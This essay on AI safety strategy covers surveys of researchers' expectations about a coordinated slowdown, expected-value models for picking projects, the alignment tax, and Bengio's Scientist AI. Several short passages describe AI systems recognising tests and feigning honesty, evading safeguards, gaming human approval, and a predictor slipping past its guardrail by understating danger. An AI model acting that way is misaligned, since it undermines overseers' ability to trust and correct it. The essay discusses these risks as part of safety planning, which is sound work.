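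Only about 9% of Field's respondents were safety researchers, or at most ten people. There may have been only seven, since all nine average scores that Field reports for them fit a group of exactly that size. Most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. But their answers differed so much from everyone else's that a survey of AI researchers in general is a poor guide to what safety researchers think. On a five-point scale of agreement, they averaged 1.9 for the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, compared with 3.2 for academics. They were also more inclined to believe that existing methods could produce AGI.

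All three sources report preferences. Someone who would like AGI to arrive later may be certain that it won't.

### What they expect

The best evidence about expectations comes from interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024 and described in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). Three wanted to slow AI development in some way. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, three interviewees named campaigning for a pause. These counts are minimums, because the subject did not come up in every interview. Nobody from MIRI took part, although McLean had approached several of its staff.

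Some people opposed a pause for reasons other than thinking it impossible. Nora Belrose feared that a pause would make alignment research worse by limiting it to weak models, and that progress would leap forward once the pause ended. Her third objection, that research would move to places with looser rules, is closer to the fatalist's. Alex Turner would have preferred a slower natural pace but considered the calls for a pause a panicked response to dangers that Turner did not believe in. A survey that recorded both simply as opponents of a pause would make fatalism look more common than it was.

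David Krueger was pessimistic about coordination but thought it was still worth working on. Krueger told McLean that people are "really bad at solving global coordination problems" and compared AI with climate change, where decades of scientific consensus have not produced effective action. Yet Krueger wanted more work that would persuade policymakers of the need to govern AI.

Several interviewees thought the field had once been much more fatalistic. Three said it had underestimated public opinion and policy. McLean reports that for a long time most people in AI safety considered governance a dead end and thought their only hope was to solve the technical problems themselves and have the first developers of AGI adopt the solutions. Jamie Bernardi attributed this partly to mistrust of governments and too little faith that people could solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore suspected researchers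 had wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

This is the most direct testimony that the belief was once widespread and affected what people worked on, though it comes from the memories of a few people, some of whom were criticising the field. By the time of the interviews, governance research was among the directions that most excited respondents. If this testimony is right, opinion about what politics could achieve had already changed considerably by early 2024.

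A more recent survey suggests that this change has lasted. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2033. However, a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive does not show whether they are a fatalist.

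The answers about priorities are more informative. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 areas as most in need of significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research. Respondents would be unlikely to want significantly more resources for politics if they thought it could change nothing.

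But political work can have aims other than slowing AI. Respondents also worried that a small group might use AI to seize power, and some wanted better preparation for a crisis. Work on these problems doesn't require a slower race. Technical research may also have ranked low because it already receives a lot of money. One respondent asked for a separate category for a slowdown or moratorium, which they called difficult but no more fragile than the alternatives. Another wrote that competition between companies and countries means people will build superintelligence. Critics objected that the guest list drew mainly on one cluster of organisations, so the proportions might differ in the wider field.

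### The closest anyone has come to asking

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) came closer to the question of feasibility. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier developers, and nine were academics. Most participants were not safety specialists, but 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

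The interviewers asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. They also had an optional question about an international treaty that would ban AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One researcher at a frontier developer said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following such rules. Others worried that enforcement would require authoritarian control, or that a limit set too early would block useful work. Almost all participants favoured measures to make development more transparent, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research.

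Doubts about verification support one of the fatalist's arguments. But someone who thinks red lines would be harmful or hard to define may still think they are possible. Participants who preferred transparency may have wanted it partly so that governments could act later. One said that mandatory reporting would allow informed decisions as the technology develops, which suggests they thought those decisions could make a difference.

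Participants who agreed that companies compete fiercely could still disagree about whether companies would release their most capable research systems. In 12 of the interviews, participants said companies might withhold them to keep an advantage over rivals. Others thought competition would force companies to release them, because companies need revenue and investors. One startup founder said, "The labs need to and want to win against each other." In seven interviews, participants raised the possibility that governments would stop companies from keeping such systems secret, and one predicted that the FBI would raid the companies. Some researchers therefore accept that companies are racing but still expect the state to overrule them.

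The interviews help explain the range of views, but the study has weaknesses as a measure of how common each one is. Ten of the participants came through personal recommendations and professional contacts. Severin Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used the AI model Claude to sort participants' positions on the main questions.

### Wanting a slowdown without expecting one

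Many people in the industry seem to want a slowdown but not to expect one. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, but they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. By July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among developers that progress might soon have to slow, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

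These statements are weaker than fatalism, because a person can consider a slowdown unlikely and still think it worth working for. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of an agreement at 10%. One thinks a serious effort by her field could raise it to 20%, while the other thinks nothing the field did would change it. Both would tell a pollster that they don't expect an agreement, but only the second has a fatalist's reason to work on something else.

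The difference is also easy to miss in conversation. Leahy and Gabe, who had discussed pauses with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, criticise a line of reasoning they heard too often. Someone would like AGI progress to stop but thinks that is infeasible, so she argues for something more modest and doesn't mention her actual preference in case people take her less seriously. She may be right about how people would react, but her colleagues hear only the modest proposal and may conclude that she doesn't want anything more.

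### Misjudging colleagues

If enough people behave like this, a group can favour something that each member thinks the others reject. Imagine 100 researchers, 60 of whom privately want a slowdown. Ten of the 60 say so publicly regardless of what their colleagues think. The other 50 would speak up only if they believed that at least half of their colleagues agreed. They hear only those ten, guess that support is perhaps 15%, and say nothing. Their silence then misleads everyone else, although no one has lied and each person's conclusion was reasonable given what they heard. Publishing the result of a secret ballot could lead all 50 to speak up without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

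AE Studio's survey contains an example of what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others in their group believe. Berg and colleagues asked respondents what they believed and then what they thought the alignment community believed. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. They also wrongly thought the community would consider alignment research incompatible with making AI more capable, and they underestimated how hopeful its members were about significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

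The researchers did, however, predict very accurately which technical research areas their colleagues considered promising. This may be because researchers reveal their opinions of research areas when they choose projects, but can more easily keep their hopes and their expected dates for AGI to themselves.

Berg and colleagues report that a majority supported a pause, but they do not report that researchers underestimated this support. Their survey is therefore not evidence that safety researchers agree on a pause without knowing it. Some suggestive evidence comes from 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking for help with a plan to slow AI (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the statement as strong evidence that support was greater than people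 had thought. This is one observer's reaction, and most of the signatories were probably not safety researchers.

Mistaken beliefs about colleagues' views may matter more in a field where people follow its leaders. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that too many people in AI safety adopted the opinions of a small elite, and one suspected that many did so without realising it. A newcomer who wrongly believes that senior researchers have given up on a slowdown may give up on it too, making the belief slightly more accurate. Correcting such mistakes would remove only one reason for fatalism, because the US or Chinese government might still refuse a slowdown even if all safety researchers wanted one.

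### The questions a better survey would ask

No survey published by early December 2026 appears to have asked safety researchers directly whether restraint is feasible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying American and Chinese experts, but about which risks they see and which methods of addressing them are promising. It expects many contradictory answers at first. A survey of fatalism would need a definition of AGI, a date, and questions such as these:

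1. What is the chance that somebody will build AGI by the end of 2036 if no company or government imposes any further restraint?
2. What would the chance be if the leading developer stopped work on more capable models alone? If the United States stopped alone? If the United States and China stopped together and could check on each other?
3. How likely is each of these events by the end of 2030?
4. How likely would each be if twice as many people worked to bring it about?
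5. Which of them would you support if it were on offer?
6. What proportion of other safety researchers would support each one, and what proportion consider it feasible?
7. What do you work on now, and what would you choose if you thought an agreement between the United States and China had a 30% chance?

The second and fourth questions are the most useful for identifying fatalists. Suppose a respondent thinks AGI has an 85% chance of arriving by 2036 without an agreement and a 30% chance with one. She puts the chance of an agreement at 2%, or 4% if twice as many people work on it. The extra effort would then reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 by 0.02 × 55, or 1.1 percentage points, which she might consider well worth it. A colleague who gives the same answers but thinks the chance of an agreement would stay at 2% expects the extra effort to achieve nothing.

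O'Donovan and colleagues would probably object to so many percentages. They argue that surveys asking researchers for predictions treat them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Their warning is fair when it comes to averages. Surveys could let respondents give ranges instead of single figures and explain in their own words what obstacles they see to an agreement. Those explanations would show whether people who call restraint infeasible are thinking of hidden research, Chinese ambitions or voters at home.

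The sample matters as much as the wording. An open invitation on a forum attracts whoever is reading, and a summit's hosts choose who attends. The organisers could instead draw names at random from the staff lists of safety organisations and from people who have published safety papers, making sure to include both MIRI and the safety teams at frontier developers. They should report the developers' employees separately, since people who have already joined a company in the race have a reason to believe that staying out would have changed nothing. Those employees would need anonymity. Repeating the survey every year would also be worthwhile, because Amodei's public position on slowing down changed in eight months.

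## How an expectation about the race changes which project looks best

A researcher who can estimate the probability of a slowdown can use it to compare projects. She lists the ways the future might go and gives each a probability. For each project, she estimates how much good it would do in each future, multiplies that by the future's probability and adds up the results. She then picks the project with the highest total, or expected value. Few people do this on paper, but anyone who dismisses a project because "it'll never happen" is doing roughly the same calculation.

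Suppose companies and countries will either race to AGI or, with probability *q*, agree on a serious coordinated slowdown. The researcher can work on verification tools or on safety methods for current models that need few resources. The payoffs below and their later variations are invented. The low-resource methods are worth slightly less in a slowdown, when developers would also have time for more demanding ones. Verification tools are worth nothing in a race, because there is no agreement to check.

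| Project | Value in a race | Value in a slowdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safety methods | 4 | 3 | 4(1 − *q*) + 3*q* = 4 − *q* |
| Verification tools | 0 | 12 | 12*q* |

The two projects are equally good when 4 − *q* = 12*q*, which gives *q* = 4/13, or about 0.31. Someone who puts the chance of a slowdown at 25% should choose cheap methods, and someone who puts it at 35% should choose verification.

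Some forecasters have published an estimate of *q*. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this plan rather than predicting it, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for". In a write-up of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the authors put the chance of this plan or something like it at 5–20%. Every value in that range favours cheap safety methods in the example. Yet Kokotajlo urges people who understand hardware to build verification devices. His advice fits his forecast if the devices would be worth much more than 12 units, or if building them makes a deal more likely.

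### When the work changes the odds

Governments may be more willing to sign an agreement if they can check that others are keeping it. Suppose this effect adds 3 units to the value of verification work. That value becomes 12*q* + 3, and the break-even point falls to 1/13, or about 0.08. At *q* = 0.1, verification work is now worth 4.2 instead of 1.2, which puts it ahead of cheap methods at 3.9. The researcher had wrongly treated *q* as fixed when her own work could change it.

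The 3 units are the change in *q* multiplied by how much more a slowdown is worth than a race. If that difference is 10,000 units, raising the chance of a slowdown by 0.03 percentage points is enough to produce them.

A fatalist can answer that even 0.03 points is far more than one researcher could manage. Presidents sign treaties for reasons of power and domestic politics, and a slightly better monitoring device may not affect their decision. If her effect is a tenth as large, verification is worth only 1.5 units at *q* = 0.1, well below the 4 units for the alternative. This is a strong reply, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of such work. But the fatalist should be equally sceptical about the alternative, because one researcher may also have a negligible influence on how a frontier developer trains its models. In that case, the estimate of 4 units is too high.

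A small average effect can also mean no effect in most years and a large one occasionally. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, head of public policy at the foundation Coefficient Giving, says policy changes little for long periods and then very quickly. The United States, for example, created NASA, DARPA and a national education programme within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik. Watney wants carefully examined proposals to be ready before the next such moment. If he is right, a researcher should consider the chance of an agreement over the whole period in which her tools would be useful. A 3% chance each year amounts to about a 22% chance over eight years.

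The fatalist's other reply is that failed restraint can do harm. Verification leads by only 0.3 units at *q* = 0.1, so a 10% chance of causing 4 units of damage would reverse the ranking again. In one scenario Kokotajlo describes, computing power keeps growing during a deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much. His group proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal if it collapses, but a government would have to be willing to do so in the middle of a crisis. Even if the plan goes ahead, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

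In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a report commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens accepts the risk that political campaigning will backfire. He does so because nobody can get a policy passed without advocating it, and because his earlier research found that peaceful protests increased public support. He admits that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why. His evidence about protests is little help in judging whether engineers who build monitoring devices could do harm.

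### Small chances and repeated discounts

People who say that a slowdown will never happen may mean that its chance is 2%. If verification tools are worth 12 units in a slowdown, rounding this chance down to zero makes no difference, because the tools are the worse choice either way. If they are worth 250, their expected value at a 2% chance is 5, and rounding down to zero leads to the wrong choice. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 essay that compares stopping the race with making it go well, similarly argues that a plan can be worth supporting even if it is extremely unlikely to work.

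Ignoring very small chances can be reasonable. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 2% chance of a treaty from a 0.2% chance, yet the lower figure would cut the 5 units to 0.5. Anyone who takes every long shot seriously can also justify almost any project by imagining a large enough payoff. But these reasons apply only if the chance is tiny. The AI Futures Project's lowest figure, 5%, is too high to ignore, although people who have spent a year designing a plan may be too hopeful about it.

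A grantmaker can also easily count the same pessimism twice. Suppose she puts the chance of a slowdown at 10%, then rates verification as intractable because a slowdown is so unlikely, and cuts its payoff from 12 units to 2. She gets an expected value of 0.2 when it should be 1.2. The 12 units were already the value of the tools if a slowdown happens, so she only needed to multiply them by 10%.

If tractability means how much the work would change *q*, it needs a separate estimate. A fatalist may say this estimate will also be low, because whatever makes a slowdown unlikely also makes its probability hard to change. This has some mathematical support if we think in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a campaign raises the odds of an agreement by a tenth, a 50% chance rises by about 2.4 percentage points, but a 1% chance rises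 by only about 0.1. A low *q* can therefore be a good reason to expect the work to change *q* very little, but it is not a reason to reduce the 12. The same applies to alignment, because someone who gives it a 1% chance of success in a race should expect her technical work to change that chance very little.

Some funders and advisers also prefer neglected problems because they think the first people to work on one usually achieve more. In March 2025, the forum user tlevin proposed in *tlevin's Quick takes* to drop this criterion and multiply importance by tractability, partly because the fact that others work on a problem is weak evidence that it is tractable. By that logic, an empty field is weak evidence that work there is futile. But if researchers avoid verification because they think the race cannot be stopped, the field's emptiness is evidence only of that belief. Dickens replied that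 he still considered neglectedness a strong guide.

### One researcher and a whole field

Suppose 1,000 researchers each put *q* at 0.1 and assume that their work can't change it. They all calculate a value of 3.9 for cheap safety methods and 1.2 for verification tools, so they all choose the safety methods and nobody builds the tools. That would be a poor result for the field if each additional person contributes less as a project fills up.

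*How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* suggests that the benefits of alignment work grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. An extra person's contribution is then inversely proportional to the number of people already working on the problem. If the same holds for verification, the best split of the 1,000 researchers is about 765 on cheap methods and 235 on verification, a ratio of 3.9 to 1.2. If only 50 were working on verification, the next researcher would do nearly six times as much good there as on cheap methods, even if she still thought a slowdown had only a 10% chance.

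*Plan 1 and Plan 2* applies this argument to money. Its author believes that much more funding goes to making a race go well than to stopping it. Extra effort could therefore do more good on stopping the race, even by the judgment of people who place more hope in making it go well. The essay gives no funding figures, but Dickens's report includes a quick estimate that work on getting AI safety policies adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. It also cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. These figures suggest an imbalance, but they don't show how much anyone spends on pushing for a slowdown, because advocates also campaign for other policies.

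Krakovna made an early version of the argument in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She wanted research teams to work under different assumptions because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. She defended MIRI's controversial research because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. She was writing about technical assumptions, but whether rivals can agree to slow down is just as uncertain. Watney gives a recent example of how quickly a shared assumption can fail. Two or three years ago, he writes, the consensus in AI safety was to include alignment research in models' training data. The emerging view is now to leave it out, because it can teach models how to evade safeguards.

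*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, such as the absence of sudden large jumps in AI's abilities. If these conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 43%. Adding an independent fallback plan with a 20% chance of working would raise the overall chance of success to 54%. But real plans are rarely independent. For example, fierce competition could lead a company both to neglect its safety research and to lobby against the rules meant to protect people if that research fails.

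Investors spread their money to limit their losses, and will accept a somewhat lower average return for that. A field trying to minimise the chance of catastrophe has no separate reason to want less variable results, so its main reason to spread people out is that the next person often achieves more in a less crowded area. A fatalist can question whether verification works this way. If the tools are useless until 50 engineers have worked on them for years, sending five achieves nothing.

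A researcher can also accept the portfolio argument without changing jobs. An expert in training language models might contribute 4 units in her own area but very little to designing monitoring hardware, so it makes sense for her to stay. But she should then welcome others' work on verification, or at least not discourage newcomers from it.

### Planning for the worlds in which one can still succeed

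Some researchers expect disaster in most futures whatever they do. In any future where they are right, every project is worth zero, so that future does not affect how the projects rank.

This can change which project is best. In the original example, *q* is 0.1, so a race has a 90% chance. Suppose the researcher decides that no safety method could prevent disaster in most of those races, leaving only a 20% chance of a race in which her methods would help. Cheap methods are now worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.1 units, while verification tools are still worth 1.2. She should switch to verification, even though she thinks a slowdown is no more likely than before. MIRI moved towards policy for similar reasons, although it had also become more hopeful about governments.

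*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) describes this kind of planning with an analogy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plans around drawing one, even if that is unlikely. Ladish was responding to Yudkowsky's essay arguing that humanity was very likely doomed and should aim to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving the odds of survival however poor they were. Ladish thought the underlying strategy was the same but found Yudkowsky's name for it demotivating. His examples of looking for outs included searching for good alignment researchers and for policies that would give humanity more time.

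Someone who believes AI competition cannot be stopped can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. If a race is certain, humanity survives only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so she should do the work that would be useful in that case. She disagrees with the campaigner about which unlikely success is more probable and which one her work could make more likely.

Either of them can go wrong by forgetting that she has made an assumption. If she assumes that alignment is easy, that developers will adopt her method and that no rival will cut corners, and each assumption has an independent 30% chance of being true, she is planning for less than 3% of possible futures. Ladish warns against relying on such "comfortable improbabilities". However, he considers it legitimate to work on something that must go right for humanity to survive, even if the rest of the plan will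 probably fail. Whether verification must go right depends on whether humanity could survive a race, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

### How much time is left

The expected date of AGI also affects which project looks best. A researcher can consider each possible date separately and ask whether her project would be ready by then. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that research on current machine-learning methods is more valuable if powerful AI arrives soon, because that AI is more likely to use those methods.

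A slowdown would give long projects more time to finish, so beliefs about the race also affect how much those projects seem worth. Suppose a safer design takes ten years and is worth 20 units if it is ready in time. The chance of that is 10% in a race and 90% in a slowdown. A fatalist who puts *q*, the probability of a slowdown, at zero values the project at 2 units. At *q* = 0.1 it is worth 3.6 units, and at *q* = 0.2 it is worth 5.2, which is more than the cheap safety methods.

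*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes the idea that an unfinished project is worthless. People could give incomplete work to the AI systems that may soon do much of the alignment research. If the unfinished design were worth 3 units in the futures where AGI comes too early, its total would be 4.7 even with no chance of a slowdown. The argument depends on AI systems being capable and trustworthy enough to finish the work before anyone builds something more dangerous.

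People may also have more impact if AGI arrives at some dates than at others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this expected impact "leverage" and considers it separately from the probability of each date. If AGI comes soon, each person's contribution matters more because few people will have had time to work on the risks, but if it comes later, the field will have more money and a better understanding of the problem. Forethought tentatively suggests that experienced researchers can do the most to prevent an AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by about 2027. It thinks funders have more leverage if that happens around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly.

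*Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, considers whether someone should take a master's degree that would occupy 2027 and 2028 and make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036. It uses estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. She would miss the 15% to gain 40% of the 45%, or 18%, so the degree is worth taking. The post then assumes that a person's work has three times as much leverage before 2029. Under that assumption, the student would lose the equivalent of 45% to gain 18%, so she should start work immediately.

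The author adapted the multiplier of three from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits the figure may be "totally wrong". But any multiplier above 1.2 would lead to the same advice, so the conclusion depends mainly on whether early work has noticeably more leverage than later work.

Dickens thinks short timelines favour advocacy over policy research, because there may not be 10 or 20 years to build a scholarly consensus about how to govern AI. A fatalist would say that there isn't time to negotiate a treaty either. If both are right, the ranking depends on how much value each project loses to short timelines. The leader of PauseAI US argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in forecasts shouldn't affect a strong plan. That is reasonable for a campaign that would seek a pause whether AGI was three years away or ten, but less convincing for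 someone deciding whether to begin a ten-year project.

One participant in a discussion of *Broad timelines* expects work aimed at an early AGI to remain useful if AGI comes late, and thinks work aimed at a late AGI is less useful if AGI comes early. This favours quick projects when the date is uncertain. But Forethought points out that some long-term work suffers if it is postponed. A group that wants to build an AI safety community in China by 2035, for example, probably needs to start well before then.

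### Funders, mentors and jobs

In practice, researchers choose among projects that someone will pay for and supervise. Suppose 30 of 100 newcomers put *q* above 0.31 and would therefore choose verification. If the field's only large funder puts *q* at 0.25 and funds whichever project has the higher expected value by that estimate, all 100 will work on cheap safety methods, including the 30 who would have chosen verification.

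The effect can grow over time. If nobody in the field can train newcomers in verification, their work on it might be worth 8 units in a slowdown instead of 12. The break-even chance of a slowdown then rises from 31% to about 44%. Someone who puts that chance at 40% would have chosen verification before but now has good reason to choose cheap methods.

Coefficient Giving's staff take uncertainty about AI's future seriously. Watney wants to hedge across different futures and favour policies that work well in as many of them as possible. He says the main shortage is likely to be people with good judgement rather than money, which would make mentors and jobs especially important. *Timelines to what?* puts more weight on acting before 2029, although it leaves open whether the field's current balance is far wrong. Neither essay gives a probability for a coordinated slowdown, so it is hard to tell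 how far fatalism influences the foundation's grants. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes it as unclear whether the foundation opposed stopping the race or just felt uncomfortable supporting something so far outside mainstream opinion.

Career advisers can have a similar influence. When 80,000 Hours decided to focus on AI, it said it was "taking a bet" that might not work out, and acknowledged that people with different expectations about AI might disagree. Its more recent *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* says that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. Advice that varies with career stage should spread people across projects more than a single ranking would, but it may still leave gaps if everyone at the same stage gets the same advice.

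Beliefs also spread between colleagues. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that people who sincerely want to make a race safer often work alongside others who want to win it, and that this makes them reluctant to support a halt. This is the author's impression, and some commenters disputed the division of people into these types.

Krakovna suggested that funders could filter proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery. A funder who did this would sometimes pay for a project that makes sense only if the funder is wrong about the race.

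## Technical research built to fit the race

If careless developers won't wait for careful ones, a safety method does little good unless the leading companies adopt it. They are unlikely to adopt one that doubles the cost of training, and they can't adopt one that works only on a kind of AI they aren't building. The competitiveness requirement follows from this reasoning and has shaped alignment research since the late 2010s.

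### The alignment tax

Much of the requirement comes from Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time. He wanted researchers to reduce the *alignment tax*, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. That could mean more money, more computing power, delay, or abilities that the safer system lacks. Christiano worried that if the tax was heavy, a developer that accepted it alone would fall behind, and the most influential systems would come from companies that hadn't accepted it.

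*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) describes two ways to respond to the alignment tax. Campaigners and diplomats can persuade developers to accept it, or help them agree to accept it together. Researchers can reduce it, either by designing algorithms that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms that companies already use.

In 2018 Christiano said that how people behave, including whether they reach agreements, would probably affect the outcome more than technical research done in advance. But he thought increasing that research by a tenth would take very little, while changing people's behaviour by a similar amount would be enormously difficult. A year later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said there was a reasonable chance that people would simply decline to build AI that destroys everything they value. His case for competitive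 methods therefore rested on what researchers could most easily improve, so someone can accept it and still expect a treaty.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, judged each proposal on safety and competitiveness. For safety, he asked whether people would like a system that really pursued its training objective, and whether training would produce such a system. He divided competitiveness into two tests. Training competitiveness was whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing the whole lead. Performance competitiveness was whether the finished system could do the jobs that people want AGI to do.

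Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and normally needs a year to train a model (the figures are invented). A method that adds 30% to the training time delays the developer by 3.6 months, so it keeps part of its lead. A method that doubles the training time delays it by a year and puts it behind. But if a law makes every developer use the slower method, the leader loses nothing relative to its rivals. Whether a method is competitive therefore depends on politics as well as engineering, and a researcher who rejects one as too slow has usually assumed that no such law is coming.

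One of Hubinger's proposals was imitative amplification. A person answers questions with help from an AI model, the model learns to imitate the answers, and the person then works with the improved model. Hubinger thought this could compete at general decision-making but probably not at fine motor control, so it would be competitive enough only if the most valuable uses of AGI were intellectual. He worried that another proposal, which trains AI in elaborate environments that reward cooperation, could cost far more than ordinary language modelling. The extra cost would not matter if language modelling could never produce powerful AI.

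Hubinger compared eleven proposals, all of which would build advanced AI with machine learning. He left out efforts to find a fundamentally different approach to AI or to coordinate a worldwide decision not to build it. He didn't argue that these efforts would fail, but his comparison can't show that the eleven proposals are better than either alternative. He also called doing nothing unacceptable because, although harmless, it improves nothing. That objection doesn't apply to campaigning for a moratorium, since the purpose is to change what other people build.

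*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a follow-up on how to get useful work safely from models that only predict, kept both tests and renamed training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness". By then companies had widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, another technique Christiano had helped develop. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model about 100 times larger. For many uses the method made the product better, so the tax was negative.

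This success shows a problem with the requirement. Companies already have reasons to develop methods that improve their products, so a safety researcher who works on one may only bring it forward a little. If a method is very expensive, no company will use it unless the law intervenes. The requirement is most useful for finding methods that are inexpensive for developers to use but that they wouldn't have invented themselves. A method can also be widely used without being safe. Some researchers now think that rewarding AI for pleasing people is one of the main ways it acquires unwanted goals.

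### Methods that developers can use now

Researchers who accept the requirement tend to work on large language models, because frontier developers are building them. They look for training methods that make these models more honest or obedient without making them much less capable. They also work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, and on evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities and conduct. A developer can add either to its existing process without redesigning the model.

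Evaluations burden a developer little when a model passes, but when a model fails, the developer has to delay the release, repair the model or discard it. Hubinger cites the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compared checks of this kind to a "mulligan", the second shot that golfers sometimes allow each other without penalty. In a close race, a second attempt at training sets the developer back. Someone who is certain that no developer will ever hold back a model should therefore doubt the value of evaluations too, unless they expect the results to persuade governments or customers.

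The most ambitious plan is to have AI do the alignment research. If AGI is two years away and alignment needs twenty years of human work, people can't finish in time, but thousands of AI systems might. The plan requires capable models, which makes it attractive to people at the companies that have them. It also requires someone to trust the results. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio asked companies not to let untrusted AI systems design the next generation, because a system can recognise a test and pretend to be honest. Wiblin thought companies would most likely do it anyway and feel reassured when the AI, monitoring itself, flagged nothing. With a delay of several years, AI systems could still help with the research, and people would have more time to check their work.

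In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025), Anthropic's alignment team considered which futures its work should address and reasoned that those with a substantial risk of catastrophe will be ones that AI development has radically transformed. This is sensible if the risk is much higher in those futures. But a researcher who reasons this way may give little thought to a future in which governments slow AI down, even though her methods might do more good there because developers would have time to use them.

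The requirement counts against designs that give up capability or need years of theory. Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI was more willing than he was to settle for an AI with very narrow abilities. Narrow AI could be a good choice if governments restrict other kinds of AI, or if one narrow system can remove the danger the others pose. Otherwise, customers will buy a more general product from someone else.

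### Scientist AI

Bengio, who won a Turing Award for helping create modern AI, is pursuing the best-known alternative. He thinks the usual training methods cause the danger. Training on human writing teaches a system to imitate people, perhaps including their drive to survive, and training on human approval teaches it to seek approval. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop a design called Scientist AI, whose core is a predictor with no goals of its own.

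In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how the predictor would work. A program first labels the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Most writing counts only as a record of what someone claimed, while direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements count as facts. If thousands of web pages assert that the Earth is flat, the predictor has to explain why people wrote them, and the best explanation is that they hold a false belief.

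The predictor then estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. Its answer should approximate P(*y* | *x*, *D*), where *D* is the labelled data. This is Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it to fit the evidence. For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor takes them into account.

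Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. If a weather model earned a reward whenever people stayed at home, it could learn to exaggerate storms. Training a model only to explain a fixed set of data does not reward that kind of exaggeration.

A guardrail also checks each answer before the system releases it. It compares the predicted odds of harm with and without the answer, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. For example, if the limit is a tenfold increase and the predicted chance of harm without the answer is 0.1%, the guardrail blocks any answer predicted to raise that chance above about 1%.

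Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past the guardrail and cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger consistently across many answers. If a disaster required 40 such errors, each with an independent 50% chance, the chance of all 40 would be about one in a trillion. Real errors would not be independent, so the proof has to assume that training doesn't push them in the same dangerous direction. Consequence invariance makes this assumption plausible, but researchers will have to test whether it holds in a large neural network.

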